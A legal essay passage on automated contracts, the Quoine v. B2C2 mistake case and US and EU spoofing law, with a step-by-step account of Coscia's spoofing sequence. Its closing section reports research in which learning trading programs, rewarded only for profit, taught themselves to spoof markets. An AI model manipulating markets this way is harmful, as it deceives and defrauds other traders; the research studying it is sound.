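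It may be hard to decide what a user of an AI system could reasonably have expected. Suppliers often warn that their systems make mistakes. If a general warning made every mistake foreseeable, article 8 would almost never apply to the systems it was mainly written for. The guide treats information about a system's design and operation as relevant, but accepts that the user may not readily understand it. The more sensible test is whether the user could have expected the kind of action the system took, such as an order many times larger than any before it.

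### An order for 10,000 boxes

For three years, a café chain has bought 100 boxes of cups a month from the same wholesaler. The chain's program, which learned to forecast demand from past sales, sets the size of each order. One night a faulty till repeatedly sends the program the same day's sales, and the program orders 10,000 boxes, more than eight years' supply. The wholesaler's program accepts the order. When the first lorries arrive, the chain refuses the cups.

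Under UETA, both programs are electronic agents, and section 14 allows them to form a contract even if no person is watching. Section 9 attributes the order to the chain, and the case closely resembles the comment's example of a computer that reorders stock. The chain's best argument under section 10 would be that the wholesaler ignored a checking procedure they had agreed on. If they never agreed on one, the chain can rely only on the law of mistake, which may let the chain avoid the contract if the wholesaler had reason to know of the error.

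Section 10 also probably does not cover this error, because the section concerns errors in transmission. In the official comment's example, a buyer orders 100 widgets, but the buyer's own computer system changes the number to 1,000. Here, the chain's program never produced an order for 100 boxes, and the message arrived exactly as the program generated it. Either way, the law of mistake governs the dispute.

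The result would probably be different if an employee had mistyped the number on the wholesaler's website. If the site provided no way to correct the mistake, the employee could notify the wholesaler and undo the order. The number of boxes and the chain's actual wishes would be the same, but a person would have made the error instead of a program.

Article 7 of the Model Law attributes the order to the chain if there was no agreed procedure, because the chain used the program to buy stock. The chain's surprise makes no difference at this stage. In a country that has enacted article 8, the chain could then argue that it could not reasonably have expected an order of this size. That argument is plausible if the program had always ordered about 100 boxes, but much weaker if it had ordered 2,000 boxes after a similar fault in the spring and the chain had cancelled that order and kept using the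 program.

The chain must also show that the wholesaler knew, or should have known, that the chain did not expect the order. Three years of orders for 100 boxes are good evidence that the wholesaler should have known. If the chain were a new customer, and the wholesaler regularly sold 10,000 boxes at a time to hotel groups, the wholesaler would have little reason to think the order was unexpected, and the order would bind the chain.

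No one at the wholesaler saw the order, so it would be difficult to prove that the wholesaler actually knew. Article 8 partly avoids this problem because it also covers what the wholesaler should have known. Under a rule that requires actual knowledge, the court would have to look for a person whose mind it could examine, as the Singapore courts did in *Quoine v. B2C2*.

Even if the chain succeeds, article 8 only prevents the wholesaler from relying on what the program did. It does not turn the order into one for 100 boxes. Other contract law would determine whether a smaller sale is still binding.

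### Consumers' shopping assistants

A household is less able than a café chain to test a program or negotiate with its supplier. In 2025, the European Law Institute, an independent body that drafts proposals for European law, published model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts. The rules too attribute an assistant's actions to the consumer who uses it, but they add protections for the consumer.

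The European Commission proposed binding rules on the same subject on November 11, 2026, as part of a Digital Fairness Act. According to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), article 26 would apply to businesses that provide consumers with software that can make contracts on the consumer's behalf. On first use, the consumer would have to choose whether to confirm every contract, only some (those above a certain price, for example) or none. The consumer could change this choice at any time. Financial services would be exempt. The European Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a final text.

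If the provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has another conflict of interest with the merchant, the assistant would have to disclose this and obtain confirmation, regardless of what the consumer had chosen. An assistant that earns commission from a coffee shop could not buy that shop's coffee without telling the consumer. The proposal would use software design to achieve something similar to the loyalty that agency law requires of human legal agents.

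These settings would also provide evidence of intent. Under UETA, the intention behind a contract may be little more than the decision to switch a program on. A shopper who asked to confirm anything over €50 has recorded a more specific wish, and a court could compare a disputed purchase with it. But a shopper who chose never to confirm anything has left little more evidence than the café chain did. Under the proposal's recitals, even this shopper would keep the usual consumer rights.

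### The omitted rule on state of mind

Attribution does not satisfy every requirement of contract law. Some rules depend on what a party intended or knew, and duties of good faith can require a court to examine a party's state of mind. UNCITRAL's working group therefore considered adding a separate rule on state of mind to the Model Law, and draft principles it discussed in April 2023 included one on the subject. One suggestion, taken from academic writing on automated machines, was that a person's state of mind about a system's actions could be shown by the system's design and the circumstances in which the person put it into operation.

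The drafters left the rule out, mainly because the existing legal requirements and the situations they might apply to vary so much. They preferred to let judges identify the relevant factors in each case. This was probably wise, because evidence that a buyer meant to make a contract may not help show that a seller knew the buyer was mistaken, and a single list of factors could have encouraged courts to treat the two questions as the same.

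Judges still have the harder task of working out what the user intended. If someone at the café chain had written an instruction to order 10,000 boxes whenever sales doubled, the program's design would be good evidence of what that person wanted. The forecasting program had no such instruction, so its design shows only that the chain wanted enough cups. The circumstances in which it ran may be better evidence, especially if employees saw an earlier oversized order and left the program running.

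Under article 10 of the Model Law, a party cannot avoid the consequences of breaking a legal rule solely because it used an automated system. The article would probably not defeat a defence that nobody at the business had the knowledge the rule requires, because that defence does not rest on the use of software.

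## Quoine v. B2C2: taking the relevant knowledge from the programmer

One night in April 2017, two companies' programs made a series of cryptocurrency sales at about 250 times the market price, and no person knew of them until afterwards. The buyers' side argued that the price was an obvious mistake, so the Singapore courts had to decide what a company knows about a contract that its program made alone. The seller won at trial in the Singapore International Commercial Court (*B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd*, 2019). It won again on the main point in the Court of Appeal, where one of the five judges dissented (*Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd*, 2020).

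### The trades of 19 April 2017

Quoine ran an exchange for cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin and ether. It was also the exchange's main market maker, meaning it constantly offered both to buy and to sell and earned the difference between its two prices. A program set these prices by fetching current rates from other exchanges.

On 13 April, Quoine changed the passwords on several critical systems but forgot to make the matching changes to this program. The program could no longer fetch prices, so it stopped posting new offers to trade ether for bitcoin. Quoine did not notice, because the warning message for such faults was switched off. Over the next six days, other traders gradually used up the remaining offers.

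Two customers, the firm Pulsar Trading Capital and the trader Yu Tomita, had borrowed ether from Quoine. The exchange's software continually calculated what the ether would cost at current offer prices to check whether they could repay. By late evening on 19 April, so few offers were left that the software classified both accounts as short of collateral. It automatically began buying ether for them at the best available price.

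Pulsar's purchases began at 11.31 p.m. at about 0.04 bitcoin per ether, the normal rate. They used up Quoine's old offers and then other traders' offers at up to 1 bitcoin. By 11.52 p.m. the cheapest ether left on the exchange was offered by B2C2, an English company that was also a market maker, at 10 bitcoin or a fraction less. B2C2's program normally calculated its prices from the 20 best offers on the exchange. Maxime Boonen, the director who wrote almost all of the program, had included a fallback price for when there were too few offers. The program sold about 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin at the normal rate, for 3,092.5 bitcoin. The appeal judges counted 13 trades and the trial judge counted seven.

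Pulsar's account held about 13.5 bitcoin, but the exchange's software did not check balances and debited more than 3,000. At 6.15 the next morning, Boonen emailed Quoine with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Quoine cancelled the trades that day.

Quoine's terms described a filled order as "irreversible", so B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine pointed to a risk notice on its website that allowed it to cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the courts held that the notice was not part of the contract. Quoine's main remaining defence was that a mistake had undermined the sales to Pulsar and Tomita. The appeal judges assumed, without deciding, that Quoine could rely on a mistake in contracts it was not a party to.

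### When one side's mistake undoes a contract

Someone who agrees to a bad price by mistake is normally bound by it. The doctrine of unilateral mistake makes an exception when the other side knew about the mistake. In the leading Singapore case, *Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall.com* (2005), an employee accidentally changed the online price of a laser printer from S$3,854 to S$66. Before the seller noticed, 784 people had ordered 4,086 printers. Some buyers sued to enforce their orders and lost, because they had realised the price was an error.

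Singapore law has two versions of the doctrine. At common law, the other side must have actually known about a mistake over a fundamental term, such as the price. The contract is then void, as if it had never existed. In equity, a body of rules that courts developed to soften the common law, constructive knowledge is enough, but the other side must also have acted unconscionably. Deliberately keeping quiet about a suspected error might qualify. The contract is then voidable, so it stands unless a court sets it aside, and the court can protect outsiders who relied on it in the meantime. English law probably does not recognise the equitable version.

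The common law version does not cover mistaken assumptions about the circumstances of a deal. In *Smith v Hughes* (1871), a racehorse trainer bought oats from a farmer after seeing a sample, believing the oats were old when they were new. The judges held that the sale would stand even if the farmer knew what the trainer believed. The trainer could escape the contract only if the farmer knew the trainer thought he was being *promised* old oats.

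### Whose knowledge, and when

Before deciding how the doctrine applies to programs, the Singapore Court of Appeal considered how programs make contracts. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), Lord Denning had reasoned that the owner of a ticket machine makes an offer by presenting the machine as ready to take money, and that the customer accepts by putting money in. In *Software Solutions Partners* (2007), the English High Court applied similar reasoning to software that calculated insurance quotes, decided whether the insurer would take the risk and issued the policy. The policy bound the insurer even while nobody there knew about it. The Singapore judges concluded that Quoine's and B2C2's programs had likewise formed a contract as soon as one accepted the other's offer.

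This explains why there was a sale, but to apply a rule about knowledge, a court needs a person whose knowledge it can examine. Quoine suggested that the court imagine the traders meeting on the floor of an exchange on 19 April and ask what each would have known and intended. It also suggested treating the program as B2C2's legal agent and looking at what the programmer knew when writing it.

Simon Thorley, the trial judge, rejected the imaginary meeting as "wholly artificial", because both sides had chosen to trade without human involvement. He declined to rule on the legal relationship between programs and the people who control them, but he accepted that the relevant knowledge was the programmer's. He compared the program to a kitchen blender, where the relevant intention belongs to the cook who puts in the ingredients and starts it. With trading software, Thorley thought, the relevant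 intention belongs to whoever made the program work as it did, and a court should examine that person's state of mind when they wrote the program.

The appeal majority agreed that the programmer's knowledge was relevant. B2C2's program was deterministic, so to find out why it quoted a price of 10 bitcoin, a court had to ask why Boonen had written that price into it. But the majority also considered what the programmer and "the person running the algorithm" knew up to the moment of the contract. Otherwise, a trader who discovered a fault on an exchange could leave a program running to profit from it and then argue that nobody had known of the fault when the program was written.

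The majority then asked whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that nobody would ever accept the offer except by mistake, and whether he meant to exploit that mistake.

Elsewhere, the judgment gives a looser version, under which it is enough that the programmer contemplated, or should have contemplated, that a mistake *might* arise and designed the program to exploit it. This version would cover a programmer who set an absurd price in the hope of catching people who mistype their orders, but who also expected an occasional desperate buyer to pay it knowingly. The strict version would not, because some buyers would not be mistaken. The majority applied the strict version to Boonen.

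### What Boonen knew

The majority first held that there had been no mistake about a term. Both programs had arrived at the price as their designers intended. Pulsar and Tomita had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, a mistake more like the trainer's belief about the oats. That was probably enough to defeat the common law defence, but the majority still examined B2C2's knowledge in case a mistake of this kind could count in equity.

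Boonen testified that the fallback price kept the program running. The program calculated prices in a chain of steps, and the chain would fail if the first step had no offers to work from. He first set the fallback close to infinity, later lowered it to the equivalent of about 50 bitcoin per ether, and in June 2016 chose 10. By then B2C2 was also trading bitcoin against the volatile South African rand, and he wanted a separate figure for each pair of currencies. He also used the fallback as a safeguard against sharp price movements and bugs, and thought 50 was too high ever to serve that purpose.

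Quoine argued that the same design showed a plan to profit from other people's errors. Boonen admitted that he chose 10 partly so that the exchange would not reject the orders. Quoine's expert pointed out that the program limited how much ether it could sell in one order, but not how much bitcoin it could receive. The expert also suspected that B2C2 had altered its code on 13 April, the day the fault began, to take advantage of the shortage of offers, but Thorley accepted that that day's changes were routine.

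Thorley found that Boonen was honest, and that he knew the exchange might run out of offers and his fallback price would then appear there. Boonen thought a sale at that price unlikely and had not considered in any detail how one might happen. If one did, he wanted B2C2 to make a profit, and he said the price had to be good enough that B2C2 "would not regret it". Thorley called this opportunistic but "in no respect sinister". He also found that Boonen realised someone's error could cause such a sale, but did not believe this was the only possible cause.

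The majority accepted these findings and added that Boonen would have had to foresee "a perfect storm of events". There was also no evidence that anyone at B2C2 had learned of the fault before the trades. B2C2 was connected to 15 exchanges, and Boonen did not check this small market every day. His email fell outside the relevant period because he sent it after the contracts were made. In any case, the majority thought that someone who had planned to exploit such an error would not have reacted that way.

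The court could tell from the code what the program would do, but it relied heavily on Boonen's testimony to establish why he had written it that way. With the same code and a less credible witness, B2C2 might well have lost. Programmers have given similar evidence in criminal trials for spoofing.

### Lord Mance's dissent

Jonathan Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, would have let Quoine reverse the trades. He agreed that there was no mistake about a term. He did not want to extend the common law doctrine of mistake, because making the contracts void could harm third parties who had since bought the bitcoin. He relied instead on equity, which he considered flexible enough to cover other fundamental mistakes.

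His main objection was that the majority's method excludes the evidence that usually matters most, which is what the buyer knows about the market at the time of the trade. If a seller quotes a price per pound instead of per piece, a buyer who knows the market will recognise the mistake. Boonen set his price ten months before the trades and could not have known what the market would be like that night. To satisfy the test, he would have had to either foresee these particular trades, which was impossible, or believe that any sale at his price would be a mistake. He did not believe that, because he could imagine an "unfathomable" market event that might explain one. No such event had happened in April 2017, and B2C2's connections to other exchanges would have shown him that almost immediately.

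Mance would have asked what any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances of the trades would have thought. If such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone fundamentally wrong, a court could set the trades aside. Boonen's email made the answer especially clear. Mance accepted that this test was hypothetical but denied that it was speculative, since the court would not have to guess what bargain the traders might have reached in person. In contract cases, courts already interpret people's words by asking what a reasonable person would have understood.

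Mance also rejected the argument that the traders had accepted the risk by using computers. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," he wrote. Quoine could have protected itself with better terms, but many victims of misrepresentation or duress could also have protected themselves, and courts still give them relief. Its carelessness did not justify a loss of perhaps millions of dollars, and the same loss could have happened without carelessness, for example if a mouse had eaten through a cable. Insofar as relief required unconscionable conduct, he found it in B2C2's insistence on keeping a windfall it had recognised as the result of an error.

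The majority replied that the traders had agreed to deal without knowing in advance whether a contract would form or on what terms, and had not bargained for a right to review the result. An imaginary meeting would give them a chance for review that they had given up. The majority thought that any more fundamental change to the law might be a matter for the legislature.

Certainty is a good reason to uphold trades that people have relied on. B2C2's software had resold nearly a third of the bitcoin before Quoine reversed the trades, though nobody argued that this prevented reversal. But certainty is a weaker reason to protect a party that recognised the breakdown within hours. Mance's test and UNCITRAL's optional Article 8 are both close to an objective standard, and Article 8 also covers what the other party should have known.

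### An advantage for the automated party

In *Unpicking a Fin(e)tech Mess* (2019), published between the trial and appeal judgments, Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik argued that Thorley had confused knowledge with motive. A human buyer who knows that a price is wrong cannot enforce the sale, whether or not he set out to exploit anyone. They wrote that Thorley had turned the doctrine of mistake into a weakened version of deceit by examining whether Boonen had designed the program to profit from errors. The objection applies to the appeal judgment too, because the majority also asked whether the programmer was acting to take advantage of a mistake. It is strongest against the common law doctrine, since the equitable doctrine requires unconscionable conduct anyway.

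Low and Mik also thought it unrealistic to expect a programmer to know about a future mistake. Programmers include fallback prices because they cannot predict the future. The majority responded that knowledge of a *type* of mistake is enough. For example, someone who writes a program to search online shops for misplaced decimal points knows what kind of mistake it will find, though not where. But this reasoning applies only to people who set out to find errors.

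Low and Mik's most persuasive example reverses the roles in *Digilandmall*. A person selling a printer types S$66 by mistake, and a buyer's program orders hundreds. If the programmer only told it to buy whatever was cheap, nobody on the buyer's side knew about the error, and the seller has to honour the sale. A human buyer who noticed the error could not have enforced the sale. Low and Mik call this grossly unfair. They think people who use automation can give up the right to know when they make a contract, but that doing so should not make them immune from the law of mistake. They would have adopted the imaginary meeting. The majority's longer time period solves the problem only if someone happens to check the program before it places the order.

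*Making Mistakes with Machines* (Dhanoa, 2021) agrees with the result but argues that the courts were wrong to consider only the programmer's knowledge and intentions. This criticism is slightly unfair, because the Singapore Court of Appeal also mentioned the person running the program. Dhanoa would have courts first ask whether a party had assumed the risk of what the automated contract might do, a question borrowed from American contract law.

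That question might have been hard to answer here. The Singapore International Commercial Court listed seven errors and omissions by Quoine, including the lack of a clause allowing it to reverse abnormal trades, which Quoine added in September 2017. But the mistaken parties were Pulsar and Tomita, who had no control over Quoine's systems, though they had agreed to let the exchange buy for them at whatever price was available.

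### Beyond a single programmer

Boonen was an unusually convenient programmer for a court to examine because he had written nearly all of the code, helped run the company that used it, and could explain his choices. Courts in other cases will often have no such person to examine.

It would be unclear whose knowledge mattered if one employee had set the fallback price, another had written the limits on orders, and a third knew that the exchange often ran short of offers. Thorley referred to the programmer of "the relevant part" of the program. That approach works well when one line of code caused the trades, but not when the behaviour came from several parts interacting. Neither court had to decide whether it could combine what different employees knew.

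Purchased software raises a different difficulty. The majority wrote of attributing the programmer's knowledge to the contracting parties, which suggests that B2C2 could lose the trades even if it had bought its program from a developer who, without B2C2's knowledge, set the fallback price as a trap. Yet an independent developer is not normally its customer's legal agent, so under the ordinary rules of imputation B2C2 would probably keep the trades. Taking a windfall away from an innocent customer may be acceptable, but holding that customer liable for deceit on the same basis would not be.

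The majority dealt more clearly with an operator who learns of a fault later. According to the Singapore Law Review, the test covers a user who realises before the contract that the other party may be mistaken and leaves the program running to exploit this. If someone at B2C2 had noticed on 18 April that Quoine's price feed had failed, and had left the program on in the hope of selling at 10 bitcoin, Quoine's case would have been much stronger.

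But this also gives firms a reason not to monitor their trades. B2C2's founders monitored trades only between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m., and the disputed trades happened shortly before midnight. Singapore law treats wilful blindness as actual knowledge, but only if the firm had a real reason to suspect a mistake.

The method is hardest to apply to learned strategies. Both courts were concerned with deterministic programs, and Thorley expected the law to develop for artificial intelligence that could be said to have "a mind of its own". But a trained system that has stopped learning can also be deterministic, so determinism is not quite the right dividing line. The appeal judges also took "deterministic" to mean that a program does just what its programmer wrote, which is not true of a trained system.

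Suppose B2C2 had trained a system on years of market records to maximise profit, and it had learned to offer ether at 10 bitcoin whenever other offers ran low. The developers would not have known that the system would make this offer, so they could not have known that only mistaken people would accept it. They might have known that some trading profits come from other people's errors, but that does not mean they designed the system to exploit those errors. Unless someone noticed the behaviour while the system was running, the majority's test would almost always favour B2C2. Mance's test would work much as before, because a reasonable trader can recognise an absurd price without knowing how the program chose it.

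## Spoofing cases: intent read from program design and trading records

Maxime Boonen's account of why he wrote his code as he did helped B2C2 keep its profits. In an earlier American criminal trial, a programmer's account of code he had written for Michael Coscia, a commodities trader, helped convict Coscia of spoofing.

Like the futures firm's program, a spoofer moves the price with large orders and cancels them before anyone accepts. Congress prohibited spoofing in 2010. The statute, 7 U.S.C. § 6c(a)(5)(C), defines it as placing an order to buy (a bid) or to sell (an offer) with "the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution", meaning before another trader accepts the order. Anyone who knowingly breaks the rule commits a crime.

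Placing an order and cancelling one are both lawful. Whether a trader committed spoofing depends on what they intended when they placed the order, so prosecutors usually have to infer intent from how the trader's software worked and from the trading records.

### Why a high cancellation rate is not enough

Coscia argued on appeal that high-frequency traders, whose programs trade within fractions of a second, cancel 98% of their orders. The figure was his own, but heavy cancellation can be innocent. A market maker such as B2C2 is willing to trade at each price when it posts it, but has to withdraw its prices whenever the market moves, or other traders will profit from the outdated ones.

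Some lawful orders come with an instruction to cancel. A trader who needs 500 contracts and has no use for 200 can send a fill-or-kill order, which the exchange cancels unless all of it is filled immediately. A stop-loss order is an instruction to sell once the price reaches a certain level, and the trader may withdraw it if that never happens. In *United States v. Michael Coscia* (2017), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, distinguished both from spoofing because traders design them to execute if certain events occur, whereas a spoofer wants the order to be cancelled.

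The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, takes a similar view. In *U.S. Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Oystacher*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois quoted the agency's 2013 guidance at length. According to the guidance, recklessness is not enough to establish spoofing, and a trader may cancel an order as part of a good-faith attempt to trade. But a single order can break the rule if the trader had the prohibited intent, and a partial fill does not automatically clear the trader.

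### The case against Michael Coscia

In 2011, Coscia commissioned two programs, Flash Trader and Quote Trader, and used them for about ten weeks. In one round of trading in copper futures, which are contracts to buy or sell copper at a set price on a future date, the sequence was as follows:

1. Coscia's software offered five contracts for sale at 32755, slightly above the market price.
2. It placed large buy orders at 32740, then 32745, then 32750. Demand seemed to be rising, and the five contracts sold at 32755.
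3. It placed an order to buy five contracts at 32750, just below the price it had created.
4. It placed sell orders for a total of 184 contracts, first at 32770 and then at 32765. Supply now seemed plentiful, the price fell, and the software bought its five contracts at 32750.
5. It immediately cancelled the large sell orders.

All this took about two-thirds of a second. Coscia gained one tick, the smallest possible price step, on each of five contracts. He repeated the process tens of thousands of times, placing more than 450,000 large orders and making $1.4 million.

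Jeremiah Park, who designed the programs, testified that Coscia wanted them to act "like a decoy" and to "pump" the market. Park took this to mean that Coscia wanted other traders' algorithms to react. The programs cancelled the large orders after a set time (usually milliseconds), when another trader had filled part of a large order, or when the small order had filled completely.

The time limit by itself would be weak evidence of intent, since many honest traders cancel old orders quickly. Cancelling the large orders once the small one had filled is more suspicious, because it suggests that they existed to help the small one. The rule about partial fills, which applied only to the large orders, is the hardest to explain innocently. A trader who wants to sell 184 contracts should be pleased when someone buys 20 of them, but Coscia's software then cancelled the rest.

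When the CFTC asked about this difference in a deposition, Coscia replied, "That's just how it was programmed." At trial he said the rule reduced his risk. It probably did, since his large orders sometimes exposed him to as much as $50 million. But if he found that risk unacceptable, it is hard to see why he kept placing those orders.

The trading records showed that the software worked as designed. On the Intercontinental Exchange, Coscia placed 24,814 large orders and traded on only 0.5% of them, while other traders filled about 52% of his 6,782 small orders. If fast-moving prices had caused the cancellations, they should have affected the small orders too. The difference was proportionally larger on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the charged conduct took place. He traded on 0.08% of his large orders there and 35.61% of his small ones.

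Coscia's average displayed order was about 16 times the size of his average filled order, an order-to-fill ratio of about 1,600%. Other traders' ratios were between 91% and 264%. Only 0.57% of his large orders stayed on the market for more than a second, compared with 65% of large orders from other high-frequency traders. This is a good answer to the argument that everyone in the business cancels orders. Coscia also accounted for 96% of cancellations in Brent crude oil futures on the Intercontinental Exchange during those two months, but that figure is better evidence of how much he traded than of his reasons for trading that way.

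The figures alone would have left some doubt about intent, because a badly designed program might also produce strange ratios. The cancellation rules made an accident unlikely, and Park testified to their purpose and linked them to Coscia. The Seventh Circuit accepted that no single piece of evidence necessarily proved spoofing but held that a rational jury could easily find intent from all the evidence together. It upheld Coscia's convictions and his three-year prison sentence.

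Automation also helped the prosecution show when Coscia formed the intent to cancel, which must exist when the trader places the order. Someone who cancels by hand can claim to have had second thoughts, but Coscia had the cancellation rules built into his software before it sent any orders. One of those rules cancelled any large order that nobody accepted within milliseconds.

Coscia's main defence was that his orders were real, since anyone could have accepted them and some traders did. A Texas court had accepted a similar argument in *United States v. Radley* (2009), where the defendants were willing to honour all their bids for propane. The Seventh Circuit distinguished that case because the defendants in it had not built a program to avoid completing the trades. It also rejected Coscia's argument that the statute was unconstitutionally vague, partly because prosecutors can charge only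 people who they believe intended to cancel when they placed their orders.

### Traders who cancelled by hand

Gregg Smith and Michael Nowak traded precious metals futures at JPMorgan and entered their orders manually, so there was no code showing when they planned to cancel. An expert witness examined 100 episodes of their trading. Other traders filled 0.18% of the contracts in Smith's suspected spoof orders and 79.11% of those in his orders on the other side of the market. For Nowak, the figures were 0.22% and 90.11%.

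Three former colleagues, who admitted that they had also spoofed, gave the kind of testimony that Park had given in Coscia's trial. One testified that Smith complained when other traders accepted his spoof orders. Another recalled seeing him throw his glasses at the screen when this happened. Smith and Nowak's chat messages also showed which trades they really wanted. A jury convicted both men of spoofing and fraud but acquitted them of conspiracy.

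On appeal, Smith and Nowak argued that they had at most intended to cancel if the order on the other side filled, and that this conditional intent was not enough. The Seventh Circuit rejected the argument in *United States v. Gregg Smith* on August 20, 2025. The trial judge had told the jury that spoofing requires an unconditional purpose to cancel, and the jury had still convicted. The appeal judges thought "unconditional" was redundant, because someone who is willing to trade under certain conditions does not intend to cancel when placing the order. In the jury's view, Smith and Nowak were never willing to trade on their spoof orders. They waited for the genuine order to fill because filling it was the purpose of the scheme.

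A fill-or-kill order is lawful because the trader wants the trade under at least one of the order's conditions. Coscia's software also waited for events before it cancelled orders, so the presence of a condition does not by itself make an order lawful.

Igor Oystacher also entered orders manually, but he used a software feature that cancelled his orders on one side of the market as he placed new ones on the other. The CFTC alleged that he would display large orders, cancel them all within a second and trade against the people who had followed him. He argued that the agency had no direct evidence of intent. In July 2016, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois refused to bar him from trading while the case was pending, but restricted which markets he could use. In August, she ruled that his trading pattern was enough for the case to continue, since circumstantial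 evidence can be as persuasive as direct evidence. She had to assume at that stage that the allegations were true, so the ruling concerns what a regulator must allege more than what it must prove. The case ended in a $2.5 million penalty, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court Orders Chicago Trader Igor B. Oystacher and 3Red Trading LLC* (2016).

More recent enforcement has been uneven. In December 2025, the CFTC permanently dropped a spoofing case against Logista Advisors, an energy trading firm, and its chief executive (A&O Shearman, *CFTC Agrees To Dismiss With Prejudice Spoofing Action Against Energy Trading Firm*, 2025). In May 2026, Sidney Lebental agreed to pay $200,000 over about 50 alleged spoofing episodes in Treasury futures, without admitting or denying the allegations (Mondo Visione, *CFTC Orders New York Trader To Pay $200,000 For Spoofing*, 2026). The following month, a hedge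 fund founder faced five years in prison over an extensive spoofing scheme (Appel, *Hedge fund founder faces five years in prison for extensive market spoofing*, 2026).

### When the programmer is the defendant

Navinder Sarao traded stock index futures from London. Prosecutors linked his spoofing to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell by nearly 1,000 points within minutes. His intent required little inference because he had described it to his programmers. In 2009, he emailed one of them that he wanted to "spoof" the market down, and later complained that he was "getting hit on my spoofs all the time". In *U.S. Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Nav Sarao Futures Limited PLC* (2016), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois found that one of his programs placed 19,888 large sell orders and kept moving them away from the market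 price. Other traders fully or partly filled only 90 of them. Sarao admitted these findings and pleaded guilty to criminal charges.

Sarao later hired Edge Financial Technologies, a small Illinois software company run by Jitesh Thakkar, to build a better tool. Its "Back-of-Book" function exploited how the exchange ranked orders. The exchange filled orders at the same price in the sequence they arrived, but moved an order to the back of the queue if its size increased. When enough new orders arrived behind Sarao's, the function reduced his order by one contract and then increased it by one, which put it last again. If anyone filled even part of the order, the function cancelled the rest.

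A trader who wants to buy or sell normally wants to be at the front of the queue. Prosecutors argued that Thakkar must have understood this. In 2018 they charged him with conspiracy and with aiding and abetting two instances of spoofing. According to Perkins Coie's *Bellwether Spoofing Case Goes to Trial in Chicago* (2019), this was the first time the Justice Department had charged anyone other than a trader with a spoofing crime.

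Sarao testified for the prosecution that he was confident Thakkar knew enough about trading to realise what the software was for. But he also said that they had never agreed to spoof the market, that he did not think they were colluding, and that he alone decided when to use the function. The judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy mid-trial because there was too little evidence of an agreement.

The aiding and abetting charges did not require an agreement. According to Perkins Coie, prosecutors had to show that Thakkar substantially assisted Sarao's spoofing and knew, or had reason to know, how Sarao was using the software. The contract for the work specified that Sarao did not want to be "hit" on certain orders. Thakkar replied that he was not a trader and had only passed the specifications to his employees. Edge had earned about $24,000 from the job and received no share of Sarao's profits.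 The jury could not agree, and ten of the twelve jurors reportedly favoured acquittal (Perkins Coie's *Novel Spoofing Case Against Software Developer Ends in Mistrial* (2019)). The government did not retry him.

It is a little surprising that prosecutors charged Thakkar but not Park, who they said did not know Coscia intended anything wrong. Park had heard Coscia ask for a decoy, which seems at least as revealing as a request not to be hit. The comparison suggests that a suspicious specification may be good evidence of the client's purpose without proving that the developer shared or even recognised it. A developer is at greater legal risk if the tool has no plausible lawful use and the developer knows the trade well enough to see that. This is presumably why prosecutors emphasised that Thakkar called himself an expert in trading technology.

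The CFTC had also brought a civil case. In 2020 it permanently dropped its claims against Thakkar, while his company, Edge Financial Technologies, settled, as Rosen (2020) recounts in *CFTC agrees to dismiss Chicagoland software developer Jitesh Thakkar*. Edge gave up its $24,200 fee and paid a penalty twice that amount. In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Edge Financial Technologies, Inc* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois found that Edge knew Sarao planned to spoof. Its employees had watched him place orders in a simulated market while he explained how he wanted the software to place and cancel them.

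The CFTC's head of enforcement said in *Federal Court Orders Illinois Software Development Firm to Pay Penalty and Disgorgement* (2020) that the result established that companies can be civilly liable for such help. That probably overstates the result, because Edge neither admitted nor denied the findings and no court tested them at trial.

### The European test

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation defines manipulation mainly by an order's effects, not the trader's intent. Under Article 12, placing an order is market manipulation if it gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, or if it secures a price at an artificial level. This part of the article does not mention intent, and it expressly covers orders and cancellations by algorithmic and high-frequency traders. A trader can escape liability by showing legitimate reasons for the order, but only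 if the conduct also conforms to one of the few market practices that regulators have formally accepted.

On the facts of Coscia's case, a European regulator could rely mainly on the trading figures and the effect on prices, and would not need Park to explain what Coscia had asked for.

Intent still matters, however. A very large order from someone who really wants to trade gives an accurate signal about demand, even if it moves the price. To show that a signal was false, a regulator may therefore have to show that the order did not represent a real wish to trade, using much of the same evidence about fill rates and cancellation rules. But it does not have to identify a person who meant to mislead anyone. EU law is more demanding about criminal liability. A separate directive requires member states to criminalise market manipulation at least in serious cases, but only when it is intentional.

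### Programs that learn to spoof

Coscia and Sarao told programmers what they wanted, but the head of trading at the futures firm from the first section asked only for profit. The firm's program learned by itself to post and cancel large orders. Several simulations suggest that a real trading program could do the same.

In *Can an AI Perform Market Manipulation at Its Own Discretion?* (2020), Takanobu Mizuta built an artificial market and let a genetic algorithm learn to trade in it. A genetic algorithm generates many candidate strategies, keeps the most successful and recombines them over many rounds. Mizuta did not instruct it to manipulate prices, but it arrived at manipulation as the best strategy. He concluded that regulators might need to require developers to prevent this.

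David Byrd's *Learning Not to Spoof* (2022) is closer to the American offence. Byrd first put a hand-written spoofing program into a simulated stock market and trained a second program to recognise the pattern. He then replaced the spoofer with a system that learned by trial and error, with profit as its only reward. This system learned on its own to spoof, because spoofing was the most profitable strategy available.

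In *Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (2023), Álvaro Cartea, Patrick Chang and Gabriel García-Arenas worked out mathematically when a market maker's learning program would learn to manipulate the market. The program did so more often when the market maker was more willing to risk holding many shares. The researchers also examined Nasdaq order data and found conditions in which a program could learn to manipulate the market.

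These results show that a simulated trader can learn to spoof when its only objective is profit. They are weaker evidence of how often this happens in real markets, where other traders adapt and exchanges watch for suspicious patterns. A simulated trader can learn to spoof only if the researcher lets it place and cancel orders in the necessary way and includes other traders who react to those orders.

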